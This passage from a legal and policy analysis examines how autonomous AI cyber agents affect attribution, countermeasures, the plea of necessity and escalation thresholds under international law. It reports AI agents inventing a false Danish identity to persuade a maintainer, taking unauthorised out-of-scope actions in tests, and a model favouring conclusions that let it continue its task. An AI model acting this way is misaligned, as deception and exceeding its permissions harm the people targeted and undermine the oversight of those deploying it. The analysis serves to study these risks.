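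Investigators usually combine several clues. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The evidence Malik and colleagues highlight includes reused code for stealing passwords, file-wiping code from earlier Russian operations, and servers that overlapped with those used in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. None of these would be enough alone. The Tallinn Manual also warns that tracing an attack to government computers is usually insufficient, since someone else may have taken them over.

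Agents weaken some of the clues investigators use to trace a cyber operation. Human hackers reuse favourite tools, repeat the same spelling mistakes and take holidays. If many groups use the same commercial model to write their code and emails, the writing may reflect the model's habits more than the user's. An agent can also work through the night, so its hours of activity no longer suggest a time zone.

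Lee describes a July 2026 attack in which the attackers used up to eight agents against Taiwanese government systems over four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, using a tool that combined two open-source frameworks. The Israeli security firm Dream, which reported the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

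An agent may also leave false clues that nobody planned. If an agent invents a Danish identity to persuade a maintainer, as one of AISI's agents reportedly did, an investigator who finds only the messages might suspect a Danish operator. Experienced investigators already allow for deliberate deception by attackers, but they now also have to consider that an agent may have adopted a nationality because it seemed useful for the task.

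However, agents can create evidence that human hackers do not. Many write down their plans, and one of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. If a defender seizes a server containing an agent's notes, those notes may include the operator's original instructions. That would help with technical attribution and could prove the instructions that Article 8 requires.

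The provider of a hosted model may have still better records, including prompts, account details, payments and IP addresses. Anthropic used its view of such activity to investigate the 2025 espionage campaign. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* notes that the company suspended the accounts and notified those affected. The victims' networks might have shown only the intrusions, not the conversations that directed them.

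Providers' logs do not always show which state is responsible, however. A hacker can use a stolen account or buy access through a reseller, and an account in one country does not prove that its government was involved. The most capable attackers can avoid providers by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Lee also argues that Chinese providers do not report criminal misuse of their models, which makes attacks using those models harder to trace than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

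A victim state may therefore depend on a foreign company for its best evidence. The company may have good reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting customers' privacy or keeping its detection methods secret. It may also have a commercial interest in how the incident is portrayed, as critics said of Anthropic's disclosure. A government that intends to accuse another state should ask the company for the original records and compare them with evidence from its own networks.

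## Countermeasures and automated defence

A state that suffers a hostile cyber operation short of an armed attack can respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, take countermeasures or, in rare emergencies, plead necessity. Lawyers developed these options for disputes that last weeks or years. A defensive agent could respond within seconds, before any official knows that the operation has begun.

### Unfriendly but lawful acts

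Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act by one state against another. Albania used it in 2022 when it cut diplomatic relations with Iran after a cyber operation against Albanian government systems. Retorsion does not require a prior breach of international law or proof that a state was responsible, and it need not be proportionate.

Retorsion can also happen inside a network. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* gives the examples of slowing down an intruder, watching them through a decoy system (a honeypot), and refusing traffic from another state. The main drawback of retorsion is that it may achieve little, particularly for a small country with no aid or trade to withhold.

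### The conditions for countermeasures

A countermeasure breaks an obligation to another state in response to that state's own wrongdoing. In version 3 of the electricity company example, state B might respond to the blackout by disabling the server that state A's cyber command uses to control the agent. It could also suspend a fishing agreement with A, since a countermeasure need not resemble the original wrong. The Articles on State Responsibility set these conditions:

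1. A prior wrong. A must actually have breached an obligation to B. In version 3, B would probably have to rely on the sovereignty rule. B also cannot take countermeasures against an attack that it merely expects.
2. Attribution to a state. The wrong must be legally A's, and B must direct its response at A. A countermeasure is not available against a criminal gang acting alone.
3. A call to stop. B must ask A to stop or make reparation. It must also announce that it will take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.
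4. Proportionality. The response must be commensurate with the injury, considering how serious the wrong was and which rights it affected. Two hours without power would not justify shutting down A's banks for a week.
5. No force. B may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights. A minority of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that limited force could answer a use of force that was not an armed attack, but this is not the general view.
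6. Reversibility where possible. B should choose a measure that lets it return to normal relations afterwards. Blocking access to a server for a day is easier to undo than wiping its disks.

B is not allowed to use countermeasures to punish A. In version 3, the power may be back before B is ready to respond. B could still use countermeasures to press A to remove the agent and compensate the company, but it would have to end them once A complied.

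### Urgent and secret responses

Article 52 lets a victim state skip the announcement and the offer to negotiate when countermeasures are urgent, but it does not expressly remove the duty to demand that the wrongdoer comply. Stroppa therefore doubts that an agent could lawfully take urgent countermeasures at once unless its government had already made that demand.

The UK said in 2021 that states do not always have to give prior notice of countermeasures or first call on the other state to comply. Israel also denies that there is an absolute duty to notify. Their practical concern is that a warning could reveal how the victim got into the attacker's systems, or give the attacker time to move its servers.

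This is a good reason to delay a warning but a weaker reason for permanent secrecy. If A's server stops working without explanation, A may think that B has started a new attack, and it will not know what it has to do to get the server back. B could send its demand as the countermeasure begins, without explaining how it gained access.

### Helping another state

A country with few hackers of its own might want an ally to take countermeasures for it. The Nicaragua judgment counts against this, because the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's wrongs against its neighbours could justify proportionate countermeasures by those neighbours but not by the United States. Article 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility deliberately leaves open whether states that were not themselves injured may take countermeasures.

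Governments disagree on whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that they may, and Costa Rica took a similar view in 2023. France rejects such collective countermeasures. Canada has not found enough state practice to support them, although it accepts that a victim may ask for technical or legal help. New Zealand is open to letting victims request assistance in limited circumstances.

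Collective countermeasures could help countries that have a right to respond but cannot use it. They could also let powerful states join disputes that do not concern them, and every additional participant might misidentify the attacker. For now, an ally has a stronger legal basis for helping B carry out B's own countermeasure than for taking its own countermeasures against A.

Agents make it harder to tell whether an ally is helping B respond to A or acting against A itself. If the ally gives B a defensive agent and B's officials decide when to use it, the response is B's. But if the ally runs the agent on its own servers and sets its rules, the ally is also acting against A and needs its own legal justification.

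### The plea of necessity

Necessity can excuse a breach even if the victim state does not know who attacked it. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it breaches. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency.

Stroppa points out that necessity looks better suited to automation than countermeasures because it requires neither a prior wrongful act nor attribution. But an agent would have to assess which interests are essential, including those of a foreign country. France regards invoking necessity as a political decision to be made case by case, which is hard to reconcile with building it into software in advance.

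### What software can check

The Articles require the conditions to be met, but they do not expressly require a human to assess each one. Software can help with parts of every condition.

| Condition | What software might check within seconds | What it cannot settle on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A prior wrong | Which services have failed | Whether the government regards the act as a breach |
| Attribution | Whether the code and servers match earlier operations | What informants and intercepted conversations reveal, and whether the evidence is sufficient |
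| A call to stop | Whether officials have sent a demand | What to demand, and whether the case is urgent |
| Proportionality | How many users have lost a service at home | What the response will do abroad, and how much that matters |
| No force | Whether a command is known to damage a type of machine | Whether someone's safety depends on the machine |
| Reversibility | Whether a tested command can restore the system | Whether people can recover what they lost in the meantime |

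Stroppa concludes that autonomous systems lack the judgement needed to take countermeasures or invoke necessity, and that states should limit them to retorsion as a precaution. Part of her reasoning is that qualitative assessments cannot be encoded in a computer program. This is out of date, because current models can compare evidence and write a plausible legal analysis in seconds.

A plausible analysis may still be wrong. An agent ordered to stop an attack might be biased towards concluding that it had identified the attacker, much as Mythos 5 favoured conclusions that let it continue its task. A government may also have good reasons to do nothing, such as protecting a peace negotiation that the agent has no information about.

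Even an automated response meant as retorsion can be unlawful. Stroppa suggests that an agent could gain access to the attacker's network and leave it unused until officials decide what to do. Under the African Union's position, gaining that access would be unlawful even if the agent never used it.

### From blocking traffic to disabling a foreign server

The least intrusive defence is to block traffic at the edge of one's own network. This is lawful in almost every case, and companies have automated it for decades. A mistaken block can still cause harm, for example by cutting off a clinic that shares an IP address with the attacker, but the defender can quickly lift it.

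Removing malware from one's own systems raises no issue between states either. An agent may need to act fast, because an intruder can spread while staff are asleep. The main danger is to the defender, if the agent deletes something important.

Active defence takes place outside the defender's network. In December 2023, a US court authorised the FBI to remove malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its activity. The FBI sent commands that deleted the malware and blocked the routers from reconnecting to the botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Owners could undo the block by restarting the router, but this left it open to reinfection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that technology companies already routinely help the Justice Department disrupt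 botnets.

The court's authority covered machines in the United States, but a botnet can cross borders, as PlugX did. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took over an internet address that computers infected with the PlugX malware around the world were contacting for instructions. Sekoia could have told them all to delete the malware, but it offered to let each country's authorities decide whether to do so for machines on their territory. The FBI obtained warrants and had removed PlugX from about 4,200 American computers by January 2025.

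DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to automate much more of this work. Its programme Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems began in 2017. The main technical tasks were to find networks containing infected devices, develop ways into them through known software flaws, and build agents that could move through a network and neutralise the malware with few side effects.

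This is harder to justify abroad than Sekoia's method, because the agent would break into networks instead of answering machines that had contacted its operator. The owner might welcome the result, but a foreign government could say that the agent had usurped its police powers. Harmless deletion might have too little effect to violate territorial sovereignty under Canada's position, but the entry itself would be a violation under the African Union's. Asking the foreign government first avoids the problem but slows the operation.

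Disabling a foreign server is the most intrusive step. Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, could protect its own system and exploit flaws in its opponents' systems, though only in a simplified environment. On the real internet, disabling a server will often violate the sovereignty of the state where it is located, so the defender usually needs that state's consent or a valid legal excuse. Only states can take countermeasures, so a private company cannot take them for itself.

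### Margulies on speed and proportionality

The most developed argument for automated responses comes from Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*. He argues that a delay of minutes could leave a victim's critical infrastructure defenceless, and that a very strict test of proportionality would reward whoever attacks first. He would therefore give the victim a "margin of appreciation", or leeway over the size of its response, provided it takes all feasible precautions.

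Margulies finds this leeway in a 1978 arbitration over air services. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on a route from San Francisco to Paris. The United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that this was not "clearly disproportionate" and said that proportionality can at best be judged approximately.

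States' leeway in taking countermeasures has limits. In the 1990s, Hungary abandoned a treaty under which it and Czechoslovakia were to build dams on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia diverted much of the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water. Margulies infers that a countermeasure should not harm a far more important interest than the original wrong did, and that lasting damage counts heavily in judging proportionality.

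He applies this to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. They are usually acceptable as countermeasures because the site recovers when the flood stops. But an attack that lasted for months, or kept investors from selling shares during a crash, could be disproportionate. It could also be acceptable for a victim to disable software and then promptly supply a repair.

Margulies proposes four precautions:

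- Reconnaissance: mapping a likely adversary's networks before any attack, including by espionage.
- Coordination: using several different models or methods to check one another's conclusions.
- Repairs: helping to fix collateral damage, through an international intermediary if the states do not trust each other.
- Review: independently investigating what the agent did and retraining it if necessary.

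He acknowledges that a binding duty to take these precautions would go beyond existing law, and he considers repairs the least feasible of the four. But he thinks a state can already cite its precautions as evidence that it acted proportionately.

The best objection to Margulies's argument is that countermeasures seldom need to be so fast. They are meant to change a government's conduct, and ministers need time to understand a demand and respond. The urgent task is to stop the damage, which the victim can often do by disconnecting or cleaning its own machines. The argument is strongest for an attack that local defences cannot contain, such as an all-out assault on a power grid.

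The Air Services case also gives limited support. France and the United States knew who had done what, and disagreed about how much pressure was reasonable. The decision therefore provides no basis for leniency towards a state that retaliates against the wrong country.

Reconnaissance meant for defence could increase the risk of escalation. In one example, a state plants autonomous malware in a rival's government networks to detect an attack and respond immediately. If the rival finds the malware, it will look like preparation for sabotage, much as Volt Typhoon's access does to the United States. If both sides did this, one agent's mistake could trigger the other's response.

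Coordination is useful, but several models may share a weakness, as most of the models in AISI's investigation did. Margulies's proposal therefore works better for small errors in the size of a response than for errors in choosing the target.

### A hospital in the wrong country

Suppose that state A attacks the electricity company in state B through a hijacked hospital server in state C. In this false-flag operation, A's hackers copy code from C's intelligence service so that C will get the blame. B's defensive agent accepts the false evidence and disables the server, so the hospital's doctors cannot see laboratory results for five hours.

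B cannot justify this as a countermeasure, because C has done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state taking countermeasures acts "at its peril" if it has misjudged whether there was a prior wrong. An honest mistake does not satisfy the requirement of a prior wrong. The rule is strict, but a looser one would make C suffer for A's deception and B's error.

The problem would remain even if the agent had correctly attributed the attack to A. B could then have taken countermeasures against A, but these would not have excused a breach of B's obligations to C. B could take countermeasures against C only if C itself had committed a wrongful act. Under the disputed duty of due diligence, C might have committed one if it had known about the hijacked server and done nothing, but it did not know.

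Whether B has broken the law still depends on the rule that protects C. Most states that accept a sovereignty rule would probably consider five hours of lost function in a hospital serious enough to violate it. On the British view, there might be no breach to excuse, because B was not trying to coerce C.

Necessity gives B a better defence. A failing power grid threatens an essential interest, and B does not have to know who is attacking. But disabling the server must have been the only way to stop the harm. If B could have blocked the hospital's address or switched the grid to manual control, the plea fails, even if those options were more expensive.

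B must also not have seriously impaired an essential interest of C. B might meet this condition if the server only handled car park payments. That is much harder to argue if doctors lost access to test results, and almost impossible if the server supported intensive care. An agent that has only an address and some suspicious traffic to go on may be unable to determine what the server does.

Even a successful plea would not settle whether B owes compensation for the hospital's losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open. B should in any case admit what happened and help restore the server. Margulies would count a prompt repair as reducing the harm, although it cannot make up for treatment that a patient has already missed.

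### The American strategy since March 2026

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published on 6 March 2026, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand "network defense and disruption". It also promises incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The strategy does not define disruption, mention international law or say when a person must approve an agent's action.

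US Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). According to its budget documents, the command must respond to threats faster than human operators can alone.

The Army is working on both defence and attack. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams defend military networks. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describe an early-stage programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would navigate networks autonomously and neutralise "identified threats/targets".

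David Krueger, a machine learning professor who advocates a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" given how current systems fail. The documents show that the Army wants to build such agents, but not that it has used them abroad. The head of Army Cyber Command said in October that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

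The government has also begun to involve companies directly. On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for vetted American contractors to conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign cybercriminals. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) says the contractors will work under federal direction and control, and that part of the memorandum is classified. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security are in charge of the programme.

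Federal direction and control should make the contractors' operations attributable to the United States, but it does not make them countermeasures, because they target criminals rather than states. If an operation would violate the sovereignty of the state hosting a gang's servers, the United States needs that state's consent, a prior wrongful act by that state, or a valid plea of necessity. The American view that remote operations are not automatically unlawful would allow more of these operations, but the host state may disagree.

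In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the programme, arguing that all Americans would benefit if businesses helped to deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). By mid-October the government was recruiting the programme's leaders, but payment and legal protection for companies remained unresolved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

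### Policies elsewhere

Stroppa lists Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the UK among the other states researching autonomous cyber defence. A NATO research group set up in 2016 worked on agents that would monitor military networks while staying hidden, then destroy or degrade enemy malware. Such agents avoid most of the legal problems of hacking back if they stay inside the alliance's own networks.

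Japan has gone further in law, with legislation passed in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces enter and neutralise servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, and the police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a foreign server. In an emergency, when an automated response would be most tempting, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards.

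## How autonomy could exploit or erode the thresholds

A state exploits a legal threshold when it deliberately stays just below it. It erodes a threshold when its conduct weakens it, either by making it unclear where the threshold lies or by leading other states to stop objecting when someone crosses it. A driver who does 69 in a 70 zone is exploiting the speed limit. If most drivers do 85 and the police stop fining them, the limit has eroded, even though it is still officially 70.

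To exploit a threshold, a state must control its agents well enough to stay below it. For example, if state A wants every blackout it causes in state B to end within two hours, its agents have to stop on time. Agents that often exceed their orders could erode a threshold by accident, even one that their own government wants to keep.

*Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example of exploiting the thresholds. An adaptive AI agent played the attacker in a crisis over Taiwan and attacked targets such as vendor connections and approval processes. CSIS concluded that China could slow American mobilisation through selective disruption and altered data while keeping the situation ambiguous.

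### Many small operations

Skilled hackers are scarce, which limits how many operations a state can run at once. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as the hackers used up what they had prepared, according to research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment cited in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Agents would loosen this limit because one operator could direct many copies to work through a whole industry at the same time.

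Suppose A's agents repeat version 2 of the electricity company example, the six-hour loss of billing servers, at 400 companies in B over a month. No single outage is a use of force, and most are too minor to violate sovereignty under positions such as Germany's. B would want to add the outages together.

The accumulation-of-events theory lets a state treat a series of linked attacks as one when deciding whether it has suffered an armed attack. Israel relied on it in the 1970s to justify bombing Palestine Liberation Organization strongholds in Lebanon after many small attacks, as Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023) recounts. The International Court of Justice has considered the theory without rejecting it, but has never found an armed attack on this basis. In the Nicaragua judgment it asked whether cross-border raids amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and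 in the Oil Platforms case it asked whether a strike did so in combination with other incidents.

Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore accept the theory that cyber operations can be assessed together, according to Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality*. NATO's leaders said in 2023 that a "cumulative set" of malicious cyber activities could reach the level of an armed attack (Giovannelli, 2024, *Handling cyberspace's state of intermediacy through existing international law*). They had used similar language in 2021, when Defense One noted that it was unclear what most allies meant by "cumulative". The Tallinn Manual's experts would add operations together only if convincing evidence showed that they came from one originator or several acting in concert.

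Victims can erode thresholds too. The Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024) observes that states have used the theory on land to add up small uses of force, but in cyberspace they seem willing to add up disruptions that would not traditionally count as force. If B could treat 400 billing failures as an armed attack, the upper threshold would offer little protection against war. The lawyer Christian Tams has warned that the theory could become an "open-ended license to use force".

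### Composite acts

Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers accumulation more generally. It applies to a breach consisting of "a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful", which lawyers call a composite act. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, explains that the breach occurs when the state commits the last act needed to complete it, but then counts as having lasted since the first act. If a composite breach required 50 outages, 49 would not be enough, but the fiftieth would make the whole series unlawful from the beginning.

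Under the commentary, the number of acts required depends on the rule. Its examples include genocide and apartheid, wrongs that consist essentially of accumulated acts. On a narrow reading, Article 15 applies only to rules of this kind, and the bans on intervention and on violating sovereignty are not obviously among them.

*Aggregating Illegality* argues for a broad reading of Article 15. International tribunals have found composite breaches of rules that do not require systematic conduct, for example when a government takes an investor's property through a series of small measures. The paper treats the accumulation-of-events theory as one application of Article 15, and concludes that the same logic should apply to the rules on non-intervention and sovereignty. It adds that this would be less dangerous than accumulation for armed attacks, because violating these rules does not by itself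 permit force in self-defence.

The argument about danger is persuasive, but the phrase "defined in aggregate" makes the broad reading harder to support, since few states define a sovereignty violation that way. Canada's national position offers a simpler argument because it interprets the sovereignty rule itself as covering a series of cyber activities whose combined effects are serious enough, even if each one alone falls short. On that view, B would have a reasonable claim over the 400 billing failures.

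### Why scattered targets are hard to add up

Both the accumulation theory and Article 15 require a series, and thousands of scattered intrusions may not form one. Belgium looks for links "in time, source, and cause". Agents could weaken all three links if they choose targets for ease of entry, write new tools for each target and act whenever they find a way in. Just Security warns that each agent may develop its own operational signature, which would make it harder to trace several incidents to one campaign.

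Another difficulty is that one standard account describes the incidents in a series as sharing the aim of destabilising the victim or extracting political concessions. If a state sent its agents only to spy, and some of them caused outages along the way, those outages would not share such an aim, even though they came from the same source.

The victims may also be in different countries. If A's agents cause 400 outages across 40 states, each state suffers about ten, and existing law does not clearly entitle any of them to count the others' losses. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier-general at NATO's Defense College, imagines NATO adding together the effects, victims and attackers in 2031, after attacks on phones, railways and a power grid. Ducheine presents this as a first, and even in his scenario the attackers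 must be connected in some way, such as by a coordinated campaign.

Finally, accumulation does not help much against pure espionage. Under an effects-based rule, a thousand intrusions that each have no legally relevant effect still have none in total, unless the cost of investigating and cleaning the machines counts as one.

Repeated attacks on the same target are much easier to treat as a single attack than attacks on different targets. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If agents can break a service again before its engineers have finished repairing it, the outage may never end in practice. Several governments treat a long or permanent loss of function as a possible use of force, so such a campaign could cross the threshold even though each attack does only temporary damage. A state that wants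 to exploit the thresholds would therefore do better to spread its attacks across different targets.

### Accidents at scale

Running more operations also makes an accidental crossing more likely. If each operation has probability *p* of crossing a particular threshold by mistake, the chance that all *N* operations stay below it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

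The table uses three invented values of *p*, because nobody has published a real one for state operations.

| Number of operations | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 39% | over 99% | over 99% |

A commander may feel safe approving one operation with a 0.1% risk of crossing the threshold, but one who approves 5,000 such operations should expect about five crossings. A government that has done this calculation can hardly claim that a crossing was unforeseeable.

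The formula assumes that the operations are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Copies of the same model break this assumption because they share the same weaknesses. In an extreme case, there might be a 0.1% chance that the model has a flaw which makes every copy cross the threshold. The chance of at least one crossing in 5,000 operations would then be only 0.1%, but if the flaw existed, all 5,000 operations would cross at once. The average number of crossings is five whether failures are independent or shared, but shared failures would come rarely and all together instead of a few at a time, and the victim may mistake them for a planned offensive.

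Failure rates from published tests are also a poor guide to *p*. Agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of the UK AI Security Institute's runs in July, while Anthropic's first review found about one incident per 47,000 runs. The rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand because the exercises, models and definitions were different. In both cases the testers had switched off safeguards, and a careful military might add its own, but its agents would also face defenders trying to mislead them. An out-of-scope action also does not necessarily cross a legal threshold.

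The calculation shows how quickly a small risk grows, but it does not measure how large the risk is. It is also pessimistic in one respect, because a government that notices the first accident can stop the remaining operations. The government has to notice first, though, and OpenAI was slow to notice in the Australian case.

### "The agent did it"

One way a government could blame an agent is to say that the agent was not its own. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants faced a massive cyberattack that the US government struggled to attribute. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A state that had launched such an attack deliberately could offer the same explanation, and investigators would have to disprove it.

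The government might instead admit that the agent was its own but deny ordering the damage. The act would still be attributable to the state, but the denial can defeat a claim of intervention, which requires intent. The accidents of 2026 make this excuse more believable. It is also open to abuse, because A's commanders could give an agent a vague goal and broad permissions, expect it to do damage, and later show B an order that mentions only mapping.

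To use this excuse, though, A has to admit that it was inside B's network and cannot control its own software. B can ask for the agent's logs, and a refusal would suggest that they contain something worse. The excuse also becomes less convincing each time A uses it, because a government that keeps using an agent after three accidents has accepted the risk of a fourth.

Deniability is therefore mainly a way to exploit the thresholds, and it works best the first time. It would start to erode them if victims routinely accepted "the agent did it" as an explanation and asked for nothing more. The phrase would then become a standard formula for closing an incident, like the denials of espionage that governments already issue without expecting to be believed.

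### Automated systems that respond to each other

Suppose A's spying agent crashes a control server in B at three in the morning. B's defensive agent traces the traffic and disables the server in A that it came from. That server also carries data from A's air defence radar, so A's defensive agent treats the loss as the start of an attack and shuts down a military communications relay in B. Ministers in both countries are still asleep, and each side's alerts show an attack by the other.

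No published case shows such an exchange between two governments' systems. It could happen only if both agents had permission to act outside their own networks and could reach something that mattered to the other side. If B's agent could only disconnect B's own machines, the exchange would stop after the first crash.

There is pressure to grant that permission. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop where military lawyers and technical experts concluded that faster attacks could force defenders to rely on automated responses, with little or no time to verify their expected effects. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that the speed and opacity of cyber operations create a related danger by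 making states more likely to retaliate on suspicion.

A government that finds foreign hackers in an important network may reasonably suspect that they are preparing an attack, because such preparation is hard to distinguish from espionage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how a crisis between China and the United States might escalate after such a discovery. According to Just Security, nuclear command systems are the worst place to mistake espionage for preparation for an attack. An agent that spread into one by accident could start a crisis before either government had explained itself.

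Experiments with AI models in war games are worrying but only partly relevant. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had models play both sides of a series of simulated crises. Nearly every one ended in nuclear escalation, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. But those models were playing national leaders, and a defensive agent usually has far fewer moves to choose from. League and Dawson ran a similar game about a border dispute, and they say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the cause of such escalation is still unknown, so nobody can yet say whether the same tendency would appear in network defence.

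### Repeated practice and silence

The slowest mechanism works through customary law. If agents enter foreign networks every day and the victims say nothing, a government might eventually argue that states have accepted such intrusions as lawful.

A state's silence alone is weak evidence that it accepts a practice. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Many victims of cyber operations do not know they were targeted, and others stay quiet for other reasons, such as wanting to conduct similar operations themselves.

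Agents also increase the number of intrusions without strengthening the belief that they are lawful. Customary law requires a general practice among many states, and five thousand intrusions by A are still the conduct of one state. An accidental intrusion is even weaker evidence of custom, because nobody in A's government decided that it was lawful.

Political expectations can change faster than the law. *Cyber Red Flags*, published by the European think tank interface, describes the view that states implicitly, if grudgingly, accept espionage for national security. An agent sent to spy might also cause small outages, and a victim that tolerates the spying may not think a six-hour failure is worth a diplomatic dispute. After enough such outages, both governments could come to regard minor disruption as a normal part of espionage. A victim can interrupt this process with little effort by complaining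 specifically about the outage and naming the rule it considers broken.

### The case that the thresholds will hold

The main reason to doubt these risks is that cyber operations have rarely escalated. A Cato Institute analysis of operations between 2000 and 2016 found few aggressive attacks and little evidence that one attack provoked another. Giovannelli notes that, as of 2024, cyber competition between the major powers had not spread to other kinds of conflict. Albania cut relations with Iran over a 2022 cyber operation but did not invoke NATO's mutual defence clause.

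Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argue in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* that rivals in cyberspace have settled into an "agreed competition" with armed attack as its ceiling. They adapt an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that enemies in a limited conflict could come to share an understanding of which moves were within the rules without discussing it. In their view, states stay below the ceiling because a cyber war would be long and expensive with few lasting gains, and because an armed attack would allow the victim to reply with conventional weapons.

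The two later developed the theory in a book with Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command. A War on the Rocks review summarises their prediction that cyber warfare will be rare and that most activity will stay below the violence of armed conflict. The theory influenced the command's policy of persistent engagement, or continually contesting rivals' operations. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller 2018) describes the same kind of repeated interaction as a way to develop norms while rivals are still uncertain about what is acceptable.

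This theory is a good argument against erosion, but it predicts exploitation. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to affect more systems, more often, and to use more third parties' machines, because they want to gain an advantage without reaching the ceiling. Agents would make all of this easier. The theory also depends on states controlling what they do. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite earlier work that distinguishes inadvertent escalation, where a state misjudges how its rival will see a deliberate act, from accidental escalation, where an operation has effects that nobody ordered. The recommended protection against accidental escalation is effective command and control, which an unsupervised agent weakens.

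In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) doubt that stable tacit limits exist. They argue that the calm may simply reflect the long absence of war between great powers, and that rivals understand their competition differently. For example, according to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he saw the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance, as an American attack on Russia. Healey and Snyder also point out that rivals have few channels for warning each other that a response is becoming disproportionate.

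*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm periods but tempt states to strike early when war already looks likely. If so, data from calm years would be a poor basis for predicting how states will act in a crisis.

### War games, ordinary defences and precision

War games with human players mostly support the case for restraint. In one set that The Monkey Cage (2018) describes, military officers and students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the situation and rarely used offensive cyber operations. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) draws on simulations and on surveys in the United States, Russia and Israel, and concludes that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without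 military force.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, objected that these conclusions went beyond the evidence because the underlying studies were not designed to test the claim. The conclusions are also hard to apply to autonomous agents because the players were people who could hesitate. Their restraint may disappear if software makes the early moves, or it may survive if people still make the important decisions.

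Many security practitioners think the alarm about agents is overdone. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, rejects the idea that the most capable models could copy themselves and escape, because they need specialised machines found almost only in data centres.

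These are convincing answers to predictions that AI will take over the internet, but they are less reassuring about the grey zone, where a state deliberately runs the agents on its own machines and the victims are often organisations with weak security. Good defences still matter. Csernatoni and Pawlak note in *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe’s Governance Gap* that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened, actively defended network, although developers have since released stronger models.

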